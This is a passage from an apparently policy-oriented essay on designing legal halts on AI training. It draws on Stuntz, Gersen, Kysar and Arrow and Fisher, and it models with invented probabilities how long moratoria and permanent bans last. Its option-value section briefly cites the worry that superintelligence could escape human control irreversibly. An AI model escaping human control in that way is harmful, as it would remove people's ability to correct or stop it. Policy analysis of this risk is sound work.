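### Why criminal codes tend to grow

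The fentanyl ban, which became permanent although prosecutors rarely used it, fits a well-known theory of American criminal law. Stuntz (2001), in *The Pathological Politics of Criminal Law*, argued that criminal statutes do little to determine who goes to prison and mainly give power to prosecutors, whom he called the system's "real lawmakers".

Legislators gain votes by looking tough on crime and have little to lose by creating an offence. Prosecutors welcome new offences because overlapping ones give them more charges to bargain with. They can also choose not to use a broad law against people whom voters would sympathise with, so legislators seldom hear that it goes too far. Governing Through Crime's *Bill Stuntz and the Pathological Politics of Crime Control* (2011) stresses that, for Stuntz, elections produced excessive punishment only in combination with unchecked prosecutors. *De-Democratizing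 Criminal Law* (2020) calls the pattern Stuntz wanted to explain a "one-way ratchet".

On this theory, Congress might find it easy to create an AI offence and would have little reason to repeal it, especially if prosecutors used it only against unpopular defendants. However, the theory describes the criminal code as a whole, which can keep growing even as legislators repeal individual offences.

The United States has repealed quite a few criminal bans, of which alcohol prohibition is the most famous. In 1933 the federal government made it a crime to keep most gold coins and bars, with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison. Congress let people own gold again from 31 December 1974. Federal drug law treated hemp as marijuana until December 2018, when Congress legalised the crop. Mitch McConnell, the Senate majority leader, backed the change, and farmers in Kentucky, his home state, wanted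 to grow hemp. Voters can also lift bans without the legislature, as they did in Colorado and Washington when they legalised recreational cannabis in 2012.

A criminal offence can remain law for decades when nobody has much reason to fight it. New York made adultery a crime in 1907 and almost never prosecuted it, but the law remained in force until November 2024. Other offences change quickly. Oregon voters decriminalised the possession of small amounts of hard drugs in November 2020, and the legislature made it a crime again from September 2024, less than four years later.

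Gold owners and hemp farmers had an economic interest in legalisation, and AI companies would have a far larger one. That makes repeal of an AI offence more likely than Stuntz's theory alone implies, but it could still take decades, since the gold ban lasted 41 years.

### What an end date changes

In *Temporary Legislation*, the legal scholar Jacob Gersen (2007) recommends a presumption in favour of laws that expire when legislators are responding to a new and poorly understood risk. People often overestimate a danger after a vivid event, and politicians may be unable to resist the demand for action. An end date lets legislators act at once and vote again when they know more. It may also make lobbyists more honest. An AI company that misled Congress about its models in 2027 would have to face many of the same members when a two-year moratorium came up for renewal in 2029.

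Gersen also describes the drawbacks. If the first decision was right, the renewal vote gives opponents a chance to undo it. Legislators may think less carefully about a law because they expect it to be temporary. An end date can also discourage early repeal, since a company that dislikes a three-year moratorium has little reason to spend money fighting it in the second year. Some temporary laws are repealed early anyway, such as the five-year bankruptcy law that Congress passed in 1800 and repealed after three years.

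Kysar (2011), in *Lasting legislation*, rejects much of the case for temporary laws, arguing that end dates don't tend to give legislators better information or more flexibility and that they damage the legislative process. The fentanyl ban supports her point about information. After seven years and ten extensions, federal agencies still did not regularly report how many arrests or prosecutions relied on it, and in June 2025 the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress might ask them to. An end date doesn't require anyone to collect evidence, so a compulsory review, like the one in Australia's cloning law, is a better way to get it.

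Nobody appears to have published a general count of how often sunset clauses lead to expiry, and Gersen treats the probability of renewal as unknown. Starting in 1976, about half the American states passed laws that made agencies or regulations expire unless legislators renewed them after a review. One assessment Gersen cites found that only trivial regulations disappeared, and that legislators would probably have repealed those anyway.

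He also gives examples of laws that did lapse, some of them criminal. The Sedition Act of 1798, under which the government prosecuted newspaper editors who criticised it, expired in March 1801. Nearly all the early state laws against riots expired after one to three years. How often such laws lapse can't be estimated from these examples, or from the five renewals of the Swiss moratorium on genetically modified crops, because people tend to write about laws that lasted surprisingly long or ended in a fight. Counting votes would also mislead, because the fentanyl ban alone contributes ten renewals, while a law that lapses at the first opportunity contributes one expiry.

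*After the sunset* argues that a temporary law can continue to affect behaviour after it expires if that behaviour never depended on enforcement. For instance, a developer that built a safety-testing team during a moratorium might keep it afterwards.

### How long would each kind of law last?

Since nobody knows the real probabilities, invented ones can at least show how the two designs compare. Suppose a moratorium runs for two years at a time, and the legislature renews it on each occasion with probability *r*. The average number of terms is 1/(1 − *r*), so the average duration in years is:

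2 ÷ (1 − *r*)

Suppose also that a ban without an end date has a probability *q* of repeal at the end of each year. It lasts 1/*q* years on average, or ten years if *q* is 0.1. A moratorium lasts equally long if *r* is 0.8, because 2 ÷ 0.2 is also 10.

A two-year moratorium with an 80% chance of renewal each time it expires lasts about as long on average as a permanent ban with a 10% annual chance of repeal, or about 10 years. With a 90% chance of renewal, the moratorium lasts 20 years on average, longer than the ban, and with a 50% chance it lasts four years.

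The fentanyl ban shows what this leaves out, which is that a legislature can also turn a temporary law into a permanent one. Suppose that at the end of each two-year term there is a 50% chance of a lapse, a 40% chance of renewal, and a 10% chance that the legislature makes the ban permanent. If the permanent version would last another ten years on average, the average total *T* satisfies:

*T* = 2 + 0.4*T* + 0.1 × 10, so *T* = 5 years

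If the permanent version lasts 50 years, the average rises to nearly 12 years. So if a permanent law would be very hard to repeal, a small risk of permanence can matter more than the odds of an ordinary renewal.

### Lifting a ban too early

The average duration of laws does not show whether they end at the right time. A moratorium also fails if it lapses while the danger remains, and for an AI moratorium that could be worse than lasting too long.

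Suppose the danger lasts exactly six years. The legislature must renew a two-year moratorium at the end of years two and four to cover the whole period. The table compares several versions. In the last one, legislators respond to the evidence by renewing with a probability of 95% while the danger lasts and 30% once it has passed.

| Law | Chance that it ends too early | Average years of danger without it | Average years in force after the danger has passed |
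|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, *r* = 0.5 | 75% | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Moratorium, *r* = 0.8 | 36% | 1.1 | 5.1 |
| Moratorium, *r* = 0.95 | 10% | 0.3 | 34.3 |
| Ban without an end date, *q* = 0.1 | 41% | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| Moratorium, legislators respond to evidence | 10% | 0.3 | 0.8 |

If legislators vote the same way whatever the evidence, they can reduce one error only by increasing the other, so the best choice depends on how harmful each error is. If a year of unrestricted danger is as harmful as a year of needless restriction, the moratorium with *r* = 0.5 is the best of the first three. If it is ten times as harmful, *r* = 0.8 is best, and if it is a hundred times as harmful, *r* = 0.95 is best.

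The last row is the strongest argument for an end date. It gives about as much protection as the third row with far less needless restriction, but only because legislators vote according to the facts. The two American bans give little reason to expect that, since members of Congress let the gun ban lapse and kept the fentanyl ban without knowing whether either had worked.

The table also treats each year of danger as equally harmful. If a company could train a catastrophically dangerous model within months of a lapse, the chance of any early lapse would matter far more than how many years of danger remained. A legislature that regretted the lapse might also struggle to bring the moratorium back, as supporters of the assault weapons ban have found.

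### Option value

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied the advantage of keeping choices open when deciding whether to develop natural areas. According to a reading list from Syracuse University's Maxwell School, they found that development should go more slowly if it cannot be reversed and the area's future value is uncertain.

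Suppose a government could flood a valley to build a dam worth 10. Left wild, the valley will prove to be worth either 0 or 16, with equal probability, and the government will know which in a year. On average the wild valley is worth 8, so building the dam looks better. But a government that waits can build if the valley proves worthless and preserve it if it proves valuable:

½ × 10 + ½ × 16 = 13

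Waiting is worth 3 more than building at once, minus whatever is lost by delaying a year. This gain, called the option value, exists because flooding the valley is irreversible, while waiting leaves the government free to build later.

Supporters of an AI halt argue that if superintelligence escapes human control, nobody can regain it, whereas a government that has halted training can allow it later. They therefore consider waiting for better evidence the cautious choice, even if superintelligence would probably turn out well.

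Opponents can use the same reasoning if they think the halt would be irreversible. Researchers and investors might not return, people might die waiting for cures, and a criminal ban could dissolve companies. They would rather let training continue and restrict it later if the evidence gets worse, because they think governments can always act then.

The dam example can show when a halt that is hard to lift stops being worthwhile. Suppose the government can delay the dam only by passing a law against it, and there is a probability *s* that the law will stay in force even if the valley proves worthless. Waiting is then worth:

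½ × 16 + ½ × (1 − *s*) × 10 = 13 − 5*s*

This falls below 10 once *s* exceeds 60%. With these numbers, waiting is still better if the law has a 50% chance of getting stuck, provided the delay itself lowers the value by less than 0.5. If the valley might be worth far more than 16, as supporters of a halt would say humanity's survival is, the government should accept a greater risk of getting stuck.

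Knowing how much harm a dangerous model could do before anyone stopped it would help to settle the argument over AI. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall published or stolen weights. It also matters whether a halt would produce information. Waiting has value if safety researchers can learn what they need from smaller models, but if they need the models that the law prohibits, a government could wait for years and learn little. The harm from each year of delay matters too, including any advantage it gives to countries that carry on training.

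Legislators have some control over how likely the halt is to become hard to lift. An end date reduces the risk if renewal is uncertain, and so does a licensing exception that lets some researchers continue. Leaving out criminal penalties would avoid some irreversible losses, such as years in prison, but could make the halt less effective. The minimum fine in S. 2938 is $365 million a year, and a company that expected to earn billions from a new model might decide to pay it. If one violation could be catastrophic, a legislature might reasonably want both prison terms and an end date in the law, as Congress included in its assault weapons ban. Under the federal savings clause, people who violated the law before it expired would remain liable.
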